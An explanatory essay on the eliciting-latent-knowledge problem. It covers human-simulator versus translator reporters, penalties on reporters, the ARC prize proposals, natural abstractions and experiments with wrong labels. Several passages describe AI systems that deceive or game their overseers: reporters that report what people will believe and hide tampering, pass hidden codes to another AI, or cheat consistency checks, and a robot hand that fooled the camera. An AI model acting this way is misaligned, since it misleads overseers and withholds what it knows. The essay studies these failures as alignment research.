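*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that a "human simulator" is a problem because it works out answers for itself instead of looking them up in the predictor, so it can't answer questions much harder than those it learned from. In the post's view, the name wrongly suggests a reporter that is trying to please people. The reporter might not even reason much like a person, since many other ways of reasoning could also answer everything that people can. According to the post, a reporter trained on perfect examples would probably learn to figure out the answer, because predicting what people think takes the same reasoning plus an extra step. The more human biases show through in the examples, the more likely the reporter is to learn that extra step.

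### Better labellers

Christiano and colleagues use a game to look for a way to break the tie. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy produces a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer even though the model has the information needed to answer correctly. The breaker need not show that this world is likely, so a counterexample shows that a strategy could fail but not how often it would. They chose this strict standard because they fear that methods that work for human-level AI might stop working soon after AI passes that level, before anyone has time to develop new ones.

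One proposal is to train on scenes that would fool somebody watching the footage, labeled by a person who knows what happened. A trusted operator could run the vault herself, try to fool the observers, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer would get this scene wrong, while the translator would get it right if the predictor had noticed the trick.

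However, a simulator that reasoned with ordinary human concepts but checked for all hundred weaknesses would also get it right. If it reasons as well as it can with those concepts, it will make a mistake in training only when the trick fools the predictor too, and then the translator will make the same mistake. The simulator and the translator would still give different answers if the AI later exploited something that human thinking leaves out entirely, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory in conditions that look harmless to people.

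The next proposal is to have AI assistants help people do science, so that people can learn more about transistors. Several schemes for training such assistants safely, including debate and iterated amplification, break hard tasks into smaller ones until people can check the smallest. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these schemes work. The operator could then label the scenes using the best understanding she and her assistants have reached.

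The objection is that this may take too much computation. Gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments, may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than people would need to understand it, even with help. For example, training a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation than training a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the AI without it. Within that limit, the scientists might never learn everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulated the best-informed people would then fit every label but miss any tampering that relied on knowledge those people lacked.

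If gradient descent is so efficient, people could perhaps adopt its results directly, an idea called imitative generalisation. A computer would search for the change to a person's Bayes net that would let her predict the footage best, and she would use the new net to label scenes. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes the aim as getting the answers a human would give after learning from all the data the model has learned from, but cautions that the idea is more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

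However, the best net for predicting the footage might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. The person and the model would then have mismatched *ontologies*, the sets of things and properties they use to represent the world. The person could use the net to predict the footage very well, but not to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

Christiano and colleagues compare her position to ours if aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code. Discovering the rules ourselves might take tens of thousands of years. With the program running in front of us, and a video of ourselves walking around inside it, we might work out in a few years which parts of the code correspond to familiar things. The right match might be obvious once we found it. But they want to explain how people would recognise the right match for any model, and they cannot yet do this. If engineers search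 only for a match that agrees with people's labels, they may get a human simulator again.

They call the problem of finding the match *ontology identification*. The usual illustration is an AI that thinks about atoms where people think about solid objects, but they do not think such a clean difference is very likely. They worry much more about messy differences that a person might not recognise as concepts at all. They were very uncertain how much this matters, and said ontology identification might be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

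These proposals move the labeller along the series h₀, h₁, h₂ that Gao uses to define the idealised concept. Each rule in the series has a simulator that applies it and fits the labels perfectly. A better labeller reduces the number of scenes in which the simulator is wrong, which could be very valuable in practice. But if the predictor has information that no labeller can learn, the labels never give the translator an advantage over the best simulator.

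### Penalties on the reporter's workings

Engineers can also choose between reporters by adding a penalty, called a *regulariser*, to the loss. The penalty depends on how each reporter works inside. Both reporters have the same loss on error-free labels, so training should prefer the one with the smaller penalty.

A penalty on complexity favours the translator only if the translator is simpler than the simulator. The simulator has to contain an entire model of how people think about the world, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. The dictionary could be very short if the reporter had to answer only questions about where diamonds are. But it may grow with the predictor, while the human model stays the same size. To count the people in a room, for example, a translator might have to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and from molecules to solid bodies. Christiano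 and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic and that the dictionary could not grow indefinitely, because the physical world has only finite complexity. Still, the dictionary only has to become longer than the human model for the penalty to favour the simulator.

Engineers could instead penalise computation time. The simulator has to reason through the whole scene to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, the translator might have to consult a great many of them to look up an answer. The simulator might then be faster, as long as the training scenes did not require very difficult reasoning. Adding difficult scenes does not necessarily help, because some, such as those containing an encrypted message, would defeat both reporters. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes this penalty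 as more promising than the earlier ideas, and leaves open the possibility that a cleverly chosen set of scenes would make the translator enough faster for training to prefer it.

Engineers could also penalise a reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it depends on. The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor produces last, while the translator needs only the earlier computation of where the diamond is. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether the screen will rip.

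This fails if the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. For example, a very competent robber might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond only if he can do so undetected. After the tampering, it is already certain that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether he will steal it. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty will favor it.

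Christiano and colleagues also consider checking the reporter's answers for consistency across many scenes. Tampering might be obvious in one scene and invisible in another with almost identical actions and footage. A simulator would report it only in the first, and people might notice the inconsistency. The reporter could then learn to give answers that pass the consistency checks. They suspect that some way to cheat always exists, but say their argument for this is far from watertight.

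None of these penalties works in the worst case, but the authors ended up more optimistic than they began. At first they thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that prefers the translator. Several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

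### The prize proposals

The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals in January and February 2022 and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It had already considered most of the approaches, and it gave a counterexample to each main family of proposals.

One family of proposals starts from two scenes with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a hacked camera hides its theft. The translator, unlike the simulator, gives different answers in the two scenes, so engineers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person would consider possible given the footage.

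Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers helped a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activations. Random answers would be less useful. However, the reporter could pass the second AI a hidden code through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions the footage does not settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

Sam Marks suggested penalising sudden changes of answer. Suppose a thief takes one second to put up a screen, and consider versions of the theft where he takes half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames of the camera. The theft has hardly changed, and the translator's answer stays the same, but the simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". However, it is hard to define a small change in the world by looking inside the predictor. If the predictor stores its knowledge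 as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change inside it that may correspond to a large change outside.

Many of these counterexamples assume that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. Some need further assumptions, and the Alignment Research Center gave prizes to certain proposals because it could find counterexamples to them only by making more pessimistic assumptions about the world. These proposals may therefore work in many situations less hostile than the worst case. Whether they do depends heavily on how complex and slow translating is compared with imitating people.

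### Reasoning about the labeller or as the labeller does

Christiano suggested in 2015 that the answer depends on what kind of simplicity the learner prefers. His post *Two Kinds of Generalization* considers a system that learns to label videos from human examples. The system could reason about the labeller to predict what she will say, or it could reason as she does, using a model similar to hers of how videos and descriptions correspond.

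The two systems give the same labels to ordinary videos, but they could differ on a video that contains only a written offer of $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple. A system that reasons about the labeller might answer "apple" because she might take the money, whereas one that reasons as she does when she looks at fruit would find no apple.

Christiano expected a search for short programs to favour reasoning about the labeller, and a search for small circuits to favour reasoning the way she does. A short program can run for a very long time, so a few lines of code may be enough to start an enormous calculation of what a person will do. In a circuit, every operation needs its own component, so modelling the labeller looking at the video wastes components if the circuit can go directly from the video to the label. A neural network that performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each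 input resembles a circuit in this respect, though training does not search for the smallest network that would work.

A system that reasons as the labeller does would ignore the bribe, but it is still not a direct translator, because a papier-mâché tree would fool it as it fools her. Small circuits may therefore protect us from systems that manipulate their labellers, but those we get instead may know no more than the labellers do.

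Zack M. Davis and John Wentworth have debated which kind of reasoning language models do. Davis wrote a dialogue between Simplicia, who is optimistic about current methods, and Doomimir, who expects disaster. In the discussion that followed, Wentworth, who is also the explainer in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, took over Doomimir's part. He noted that he was playing a character and would not necessarily say all of it himself.

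Simplicia accepts that if we searched all possible programs for the one that gets the most reward, we would find one whose only goal is to seize the reward button. She does not think this tells us much about a model that first learned to predict text and then received limited fine-tuning. To her, such models seem to reason with human concepts rather than about their human raters. GPT-4 could explain how to bribe a labeller, since people discuss bribery on the internet, but it did not try to bribe its own labellers.

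Doomimir replies that the connection between a $100 offer and the label "apple" is very easy to learn, and that pretraining on the internet makes it easier. His example is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned to hold itself between the ball and the camera, so it looked to people as if it had succeeded. Simplicia answers that this system learned entirely from reward, without any pretraining, and that she would be very nervous about building powerful AI that way.

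Doomimir also argues that language models do not offer bribes because bribes would not work, since labellers know the model is unlikely to pay. He describes a Boy Scout exercise in which people had to persuade a partner to open a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed, and only two people succeeded. One paid his partner a dollar, and the other, Wentworth, tricked his partner into thinking the exercise was over. Doomimir therefore expects models to exploit less visible weaknesses. For example, a model might learn the truth about a subject from experts' papers but still learn to repeat a common falsehood because the raters believe it.

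If he is right, the absence of bribes is weak evidence for Simplicia's view, because a model that reasoned about its labellers would not offer a bribe it expected them to refuse. Common falsehoods do not settle the question either, because a model that reasoned as most people do would repeat them too. A better test would use predictable errors unrelated to how the labeller thinks about the case, such as the slip on a banana peel in Yudkowsky's example. A model that reproduced those errors would have learned something about the labeller beyond her way of thinking.

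Simplicia mainly asks for evidence, since researchers can study current systems before more dangerous ones exist. Doomimir agrees that they can, but he warns that an experiment that uses human ratings to measure success will not detect errors that the raters share. Researchers need a standard better than the training labels, as in the experiments where a strong model learns from a weaker one.

### A short list of hard questions

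The human simulator and the translator agree on every question people can answer, but they disagree on some that people can't. Collin Burns, who has worked on finding what language models represent as true, has argued that the answers to a short list of the questions they disagree on might be enough to single out the translator.

The arithmetic supports him if there are not too many candidate rules. A well-chosen yes-or-no question can eliminate half of the remaining rules, so 10 answers could pick out one rule from about a thousand, and 20 could pick out one from about a million. Engineers might get a few such answers by running an expensive experiment or waiting for an event. This would not satisfy Christiano and colleagues, who want a method that works for every possible predictor, but it could be good enough when the translator is one of a small number of plausible rules.

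Gao replied that a rule can have a short description and still be very hard for a neural network to find. For example, a lock's 40-bit code is short, but there are about a trillion possible codes, and a guess with 39 correct bits opens the lock no further than a guess with none. Gradient descent would be useless here, because it relies on small changes that each improve the result a little.

A list of hard questions can similarly identify the translator without leading training to it. Gradient descent starts from the network's initial state rather than from a list of candidate rules, and the human simulator may be much easier to reach from there. Burns's argument is therefore most convincing if the model already represents the truth in a form that a probe, a simple classifier applied to its activations, could detect. If the translation is long and messy, a few correct answers would let engineers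 confirm that they had found the translator but would give them little help in finding it.

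## Why prediction might also produce the true concept

The length of the translation depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor already uses something like the concept of a tree to make predictions, a reporter has little to translate. John Wentworth, who spoke for Doomimir in the debate about bribes, is pessimistic about training on human ratings, but he has argued since 2020 that predictors will probably contain many of the concepts people have in mind.

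### Why a limited predictor would need trees

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from the same difficulty as Gao's example of a human with a molecular simulation. A model of every molecule in a forest could predict anything the trees will do without containing a usable concept of a tree. Yet networks that learn by prediction often do contain one, which can be as simple as the activity of a single neuron or a direction in the activations of a few neurons. This happens across many network designs and datasets, so Wentworth suspects the cause is something about trees themselves.

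He calls "tree" a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps whatever about a thing is relevant far away from it. Most of the detail in a tree isn't relevant at a distance. Moving one molecule in a leaf slightly changes the air around it, but the motion of countless other molecules swamps that change before it reaches an observer. The fact that the tree is an oak and will drop acorns still matters far away. A molecular simulation doesn't need to separate important facts from unimportant ones, because it carries every detail forward from one moment to the next. A real network has far too little capacity for that, but a good summary lets it make distant predictions with little computation.

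The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this to learners in general. The introduction *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* defines it as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on the same summaries. Wentworth's slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, add that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that science could not work as it does unless such summaries were common.

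One reader of *Alignment By Default* noted that people and image-recognition networks both seem to have a concept of a tree, while neither seems to have a concept of "head or thumb but not any other body part". He thought this depends on the learner as well as on the world. Brains look for patterns that recur and are coherent in space and time, and image networks do so to a lesser extent. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that we can expect shared abstractions only from systems that observe the world in similar ways. Its example is a pair of systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Wentworth accepts that abstractions depend on data. He says that people who have never encountered snow have no concept of it, but would recognise it at once as a kind of thing if you took them somewhere snowy.

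Unlike predicting labels, predicting an object's distant effects gives a model a use for the true concept of a tree, as does data on what objects later turn out to be. A papier-mâché replica of an oak drops no acorns, so a summary that helped to predict such effects would exclude it.

### The window for noisy labels

Wentworth asked whether the same holds for human values. He reasoned that "human" is a natural abstraction much as "tree" is, and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictors would end up with a simple representation of human values.

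He later said that nearly everyone he talked to had misread him. He was confident only that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions (the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people). He was much less sure about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. He meant the 70% to cover the inputs together with the general hypothesis, and he has since raised it to at least 85%. The misreading is understandable, because the post itself attaches the figure to values. The correction weakens the argument, because a model could have excellent concepts of trees and people without any single concept of what people want for them.

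The next step is to train a second learner on data about what people want. Wentworth accepts that a learner that fitted such data exactly would learn only a proxy for human values, but he hopes the data are too noisy for that. If the second learner can draw on a predictor that already has a simple representation of human values, it can score well by using that representation as a proxy for the process that produced the data. It may then never learn to model the process itself, even though doing so would score better.

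For this to work, the data must be good enough to suggest the concept but too poor to reveal the process. Wentworth warns that there may be no window between the two. The tree example roughly shows where one could lie. Suppose a predictor holds a million concepts, including "tree", and the second learner can use any of them equally easily. Picking out trees then takes about 20 bits, or 20 well-chosen labels, as with Burns's list of questions. Suppose also that the predictor has no concept matching the labeller's own rule, and that spelling it out would take 500 bits. In the earlier calculation, using true trees in place of her rule took 741 extra bits over 10,000 labels, so it would take 500 extra bits over about 6,700. Beyond that point, using her rule would take fewer bits overall. If these were the learner's only options, the window would run from about 20 labels to about 6,700.

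Suppose that a random fifth of the labels are reversed. Each label then carries less information, and the learner needs about 72 of them to find the concept of a tree. But a replica labelled "tree" now looks much like any other error, so the labeller's rule doesn't improve the fit enough to justify its length until about 47,000 labels. Random noise widens the window between these two points, which is why Wentworth can hope for bad data.

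He doesn't expect most training objectives to have a window, because he thinks the proxy is usually so far from what people want that even a little data is enough to tell them apart. Engineers might still reach a workable objective by trying many and keeping the AIs that seem to behave well. But they would then be selecting for behaviour that looks good to them, which is itself a proxy for good behaviour. He put the chance of success at 10–20% if the predictor does represent human values simply. For the whole path, he gave about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

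### Concepts of what people say

A commenter argued that the odds are low because an AI that is extremely good at prediction will probably have concepts of what people say about values, as well as a concept of human values. It will probably have a separate concept of what each of several groups says. If the labels come from what people say, one of these concepts will almost certainly match the labels better than the real values do, and having more groups makes a close match more likely.

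Wentworth called this a great explanation of why he expects the plan to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. When asked, he said it was basically the source of his 10–20%. The commenter also wondered whether engineers could temporarily remove the concepts of what people say, which may be easier to identify than the true values, but did not think this was likely to work.

In the calculation above, the window lasted for thousands of labels because the labeller's rule took 500 bits to describe. A model that has read a lot of human writing may already have a concept of what people call trees, in which case that concept and the true one each take about 20 bits to describe. The labeller mistakes a good replica for a tree about once in every 111 objects. Her first mistake puts the true concept about 8 bits behind, which makes her rule roughly 300 times more likely by this measure,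 so the window shrinks to about a hundred labels.

Another commenter on the original post drew a similar distinction between two meanings of "human values". The first is whatever an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, which he said he wouldn't recognise if he saw ten examples of it. The second is what people mean by the phrase. A model of human language would learn the second meaning without any help from natural abstractions, but he called it a mess of contradictions and wouldn't want to live with an AI that maximised it.

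A commenter on a later post, Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, gives a good reply to part of this. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps you predict the errors that different students will make. In the same way, the commenter argues, people often try and fail to say what they would value if they thought harder, and a predictor could forecast their attempts more easily if it represented what they were failing to say. He finds such a concept useful when he watches a young cousin grow up, because he can partly foresee what the cousin will come to care about. This is close to Gao's idealised concept, so representing that concept could help a model predict human behaviour.

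The students are easier to predict because their attempts scatter around one answer. If they had all learned the same wrong method, knowing that method would be enough to predict their answers. The commenter also sees little reason to expect an AI's own values to be closely related to its representation of ours. He thinks that representation would be useful mainly to researchers who could find it and had a separate way of giving an AI its goals.

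### When one ontology must contain another's concepts

The argument so far gives reasons to expect shared concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that they must exist under certain conditions. It starts from the problem that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different inner workings.

The theory concerns two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every outcome. Each explains the observations with latent variables, and Alice's may be nothing like Bob's. The theory requires only that each reasoner's latents *mediate* between X₁ and X₂, so that once you know the latents, X₁ gives you no further information about X₂. If X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 500 rolls of the same loaded die, the die's bias is a mediator, because it accounts for everything the two batches have in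 common.

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever Bob's is. Wentworth and Lorell show that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that X₁ alone determines it, and so does X₂ alone. The bias of the die satisfies this approximately, since either batch of rolls gives nearly the same estimate. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is another example. Any reasonably large portion of the gas gives the same temperature, and if two portions are far enough apart, their molecules have almost nothing else in common.

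Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it must capture everything they have in common. Alice's latent can be determined from either observation alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. Redundancy is also necessary if this is to hold for every latent Bob could choose. He could choose X₁ or X₂ itself, since each trivially mediates, so each must determine Alice's latent on its own.

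The result also holds approximately, with the error measured in bits. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The side that comes up more often in the first batch nearly always does in the second too, and someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side was more common in the first. So knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

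If a human concept is a natural latent over things that an AI also predicts and explains, the AI's ontology must contain enough information to reconstruct that concept, however alien the ontology is otherwise. But a pair of observations may have no natural latent. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the translation is or how much computation it takes, and in the SmartVault example these two factors determined whether training would prefer the direct translator. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and say the agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

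The approximate version can also fail on replicas. Let X₁ be how an object looks to the labeller and X₂ what somebody finds on cutting it open. Cutting the object open shows whether it is a tree. Its look also shows this, except among the 5,090 objects that look like trees, and the remaining uncertainty averages only 0.065 bits over all 10,000 objects. That is about as good an approximation as the coin. But Bob may use the object's look as his latent, and all of the 0.065 bits then concern the difference between oaks and good replicas. Bob therefore cannot tell them apart, even though the guarantee holds to a close approximation.

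### Reliable and unreliable sources

Representing truth can also help a model predict text. Some writers are more reliable than others, and a model that infers which kind of writer produced a text can better predict what comes next. Truth would then be a hidden cause of many different sentences, much as a die's bias is a hidden cause of many rolls.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that language models group sources into *personas*. The BBC and the New York Times share a formal style and many beliefs, so a model could group them together and, on a subject where its training data includes only one of them, predict that the other would be about as truthful. To test the idea, the researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on invented arithmetic. Each equation began with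 a symbol for the agent who wrote it. Every operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time.

In one experiment, three agents used all four operators, and four newer agents used only three of them. The experiment tested what the model would predict for the newer agents on the fourth operator. When two of the original agents were truthful about every operator and the third about none, the model predicted that each newer agent would continue its record of truthful or untruthful answers. When each original agent was truthful about a different pair of operators, this pattern disappeared, and the model predicted a false answer from the most truthful newer agent. The data included true answers for every operator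 in both cases, but only in the first did the same agents give true answers for all four.

Probes could read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever kind of agent was writing. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the persona. In this small case, the model learned the unreliable agents' answers without losing the reliable agents' answers.

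They looked for the same thing in Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on true answers to questions that people often get wrong, and tested it on 164 other questions. Human judges rated 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32% before fine-tuning, although the facts in the two sets were unrelated. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the share to 7%, and fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions did not raise it. Before the model wrote an answer, a probe could also predict somewhat better than chance whether it would be truthful. But superficial habits such as answering "no" may score well on this test, since many of its questions assume something false. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

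Joshi and colleagues rely on features that reliable writers share. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that a model can learn to separate true from false without any clue from style if true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. As evidence that real text has this property, they cite a collection of news articles in which about 2% of the events mentioned are labelled certainly false. Two events from the same article are both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because the labels record whether an event happened according to the article, not whether the article's statements are true. If a reporter correctly writes that a planned strike never took place, the strike is labelled false even though the statement is true.

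Their main experiment uses sequences of four tokens, a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct in 99% of the sequences and random in the rest. A model that detects a wrong first attribute can stop expecting the second to be right. With a very large number of possible attributes, this lowers the average prediction loss by one bit per sequence if half the sequences are true, but by only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

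Even this small gain was enough for a one-layer transformer to encode whether a sequence was true. The model memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 training steps, and at first it also predicted them after false beginnings. A linear classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the sequence was true only after about 7,500 steps. Around the same time, the model's predictions after false beginnings became less confident.

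Ravfogel and colleagues explain the mechanism with an even simpler network. Given "France, Paris", it retrieves the attribute it has memorised for France and subtracts the one in the input. If they match, much of the signal cancels out, leaving a shorter vector. The network then rescales all vectors to the same length, which amplifies what remains when the pair is true and makes the next prediction more confident. The same two stages appeared when they trained somewhat larger transformers on short factual sentences. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, the probability of the correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

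In these experiments, though, "true" means the attribute that usually goes with a subject. If every source in the data had named the same wrong capital for France, the model would have memorised that city, and Paris would have counted as the error. The false attributes were also random, and random errors are the easiest to separate from the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on maths problems that each appeared with one correct and one incorrect solution. He found a modest preference for the correct solutions when the errors were random, but it disappeared in nearly all of his tests when the errors followed one consistent false rule.

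Personas have a similar limit. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field believe. If every group of writers gets a question wrong, a model that learned to write like the experts would have no reliable group to learn from on that question. Joshi and colleagues also do not expect truthfulness to carry over to subjects on which the training data contain no true statements.

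### Whether the concepts survive as models improve

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects. He gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right. If so, he would expect nearly every technical approach to alignment to fail, including training an AI to follow instructions, because the words in the instructions would have no faithful equivalent inside the AI.

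Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in such an AI. He expects its concepts to differ more from ours when they concern possible actions, and most when they are *reflective*, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI with nothing like mental effort might have no concept of "easy to understand", or might have several, each about how well a different method works on a problem. He considers human values heavily reflective, and others in the discussion mention pain and the wish to control one's own future. One reader objected that he could learn what an alien species found easy to understand by studying it, without finding the same things easy himself. That seems right, but the AI would then have the concept as part of its model of people, much as Gao expects it to have the human rule for trees.

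Gao's doubt extends to trees themselves. In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* he expects a model's ontology to move further from ours as the model becomes more capable, especially beyond the human level. Wentworth's argument gives him some support, because it depends on predictors having too little capacity to keep track of everything. Wentworth makes an exception for AIs with enough hardware to use abstractions too large for a human brain. Such a model might track plant lineages, tissues and growth habits separately, and group them as trees only when it needs to predict what people will say.

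## Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers can't yet check whether a superhuman model would still use a concept of a tree, but they can train today's models on labels they know to be wrong and compare the models' answers with the right ones. A model that gets the right answers anyway has learned something closer to the idealised concept than to the labeller's rule. In the experiments so far, the outcome has depended more on whether the model could learn to predict the mistakes than on how many labels were wrong.

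### How mistakes add up

Suppose three people label each photograph, and each of them is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 21.6% of the photographs and exactly two are right on another 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If they all mislabel the same photographs, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

Real mistakes usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a fifth of the photographs are misleading, and each person labels only 20% of those correctly but 70% of the rest. Each person is still right about 60% of the photographs overall.

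| Number of raters | Majority right if all mistakes are independent | Majority right if a fifth of the photographs are misleading | Majority right if everyone makes the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.8% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 60% |

With three raters, the misleading photographs make no difference to the total. With 101, the majority is right about practically all the ordinary photographs and wrong about practically all the misleading ones, because extra labels remove random mistakes but make systematic ones almost certain. A network that gives similar answers to similar images in effect takes a vote among their labels, so roughly the same arithmetic applies to training.

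### Labels that are nearly all wrong

A network can learn from labels that are hardly better than chance. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added 100 images with labels drawn at random from the ten digits. Among images of any given digit, about 11 of every 101 labels were therefore correct, while each wrong digit appeared about 10 times. A small convolutional network trained on this data still classified 91% of the test digits correctly.

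Networks tolerated less label noise when the images were harder to classify. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Rolnick and colleagues added five random labels for each correct one, and the right class was among the network's top five guesses about 70% of the time. Larger networks generally tolerated noise better.

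Their explanation is that random labels push the network's weights in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the small surplus of correct labels keeps pushing them the same way. Training with more random labels takes more correct ones too. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

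This suggests an objection to Gao's argument. If networks are so robust to label noise, a few papier-mâché trees in the training data should hardly matter.

Rolnick and colleagues tested label noise that followed a pattern. They added 20 noisy labels for each correct one and made some wrong digits more common than others, such as those a network most often confused with the right one. This did little harm until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one.

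But in all these experiments, the chance of a wrong label depended at most on which digit the image showed, not on the particular image. A neat 7 and a smudged 7 were equally likely to be labelled "1". Until the network began to fail, the right label was the most common one for every recognisable kind of image, so the best way to predict the labels was to learn the digits. For good replicas of trees, however, the most common label is wrong. The objection therefore holds for mistakes that nobody could predict from the image, but Yudkowsky was worried about predictable ones.

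### Mistakes that people really made

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied labeling mistakes already present in ten widely used datasets. They used trained networks to flag suspicious labels, and then five crowdworkers judged each flagged example, or each of a sample of flagged examples in the largest datasets. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong on average. Of the 50,000 ImageNet images they examined, 2,916 failed the workers' check, and a majority of the workers agreed on a replacement label for 1,428 of these.

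They then tested 34 existing networks on the 1,428 images. Four of the networks show the pattern and its limits:

| Network | Gave the original, wrong label | Gave the corrected label | Had the corrected label in its top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch version) | 13.5% | 73.7% | 98.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 99.6% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% | 89.3% |

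NASNet-large, a large, powerful network, ranked first of the 34 on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, ranked last on the original labels and first on the corrected ones. None of the networks had trained on these images, so NASNet-large could not have memorised their labels. It had apparently learned something about which wrong labels people give to which images.

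The evidence is weaker than the reversal suggests. A ResNet-50 flagged the suspect labels, and workers chose between the original label and the one the ResNet-50 predicted. This may have favoured similar networks, and two ResNets did rank highest on the corrected labels. AlexNet, an older and weaker network, ranked last, so lower capacity alone does not make a network do better on them. Northcutt and colleagues also leave open whether the large networks had learned mistakes from their training data or engineers had tuned their designs to this test set.

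Even NASNet-large gave the corrected label more than three times as often as the wrong one. When its first guess was not the corrected label, that label was usually among its next few guesses, so it had learned to recognise most of these objects.

The corrections are human judgements too. One ImageNet picture was labelled "tick", and the workers changed it to "scorpion", the network's suggestion, but the animal is a camel spider. Experts, who spent an average of 67 seconds on each image compared with the workers' 5, decided more often that neither label was right. They also found mistakes among images that the network had not flagged, which led Northcutt and colleagues to estimate that closer to 20% of these ImageNet labels have something wrong with them.

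Researchers can sometimes get labels from somebody with better evidence instead of correcting the existing ones. Radiologists grade X-rays of arthritic knees for severity, but Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict from the X-ray how much pain the patient reported. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and checked it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295. If some features that radiologists ignore go with pain, training a network to predict pain rewards it for using them, while training it only on the grades does not.

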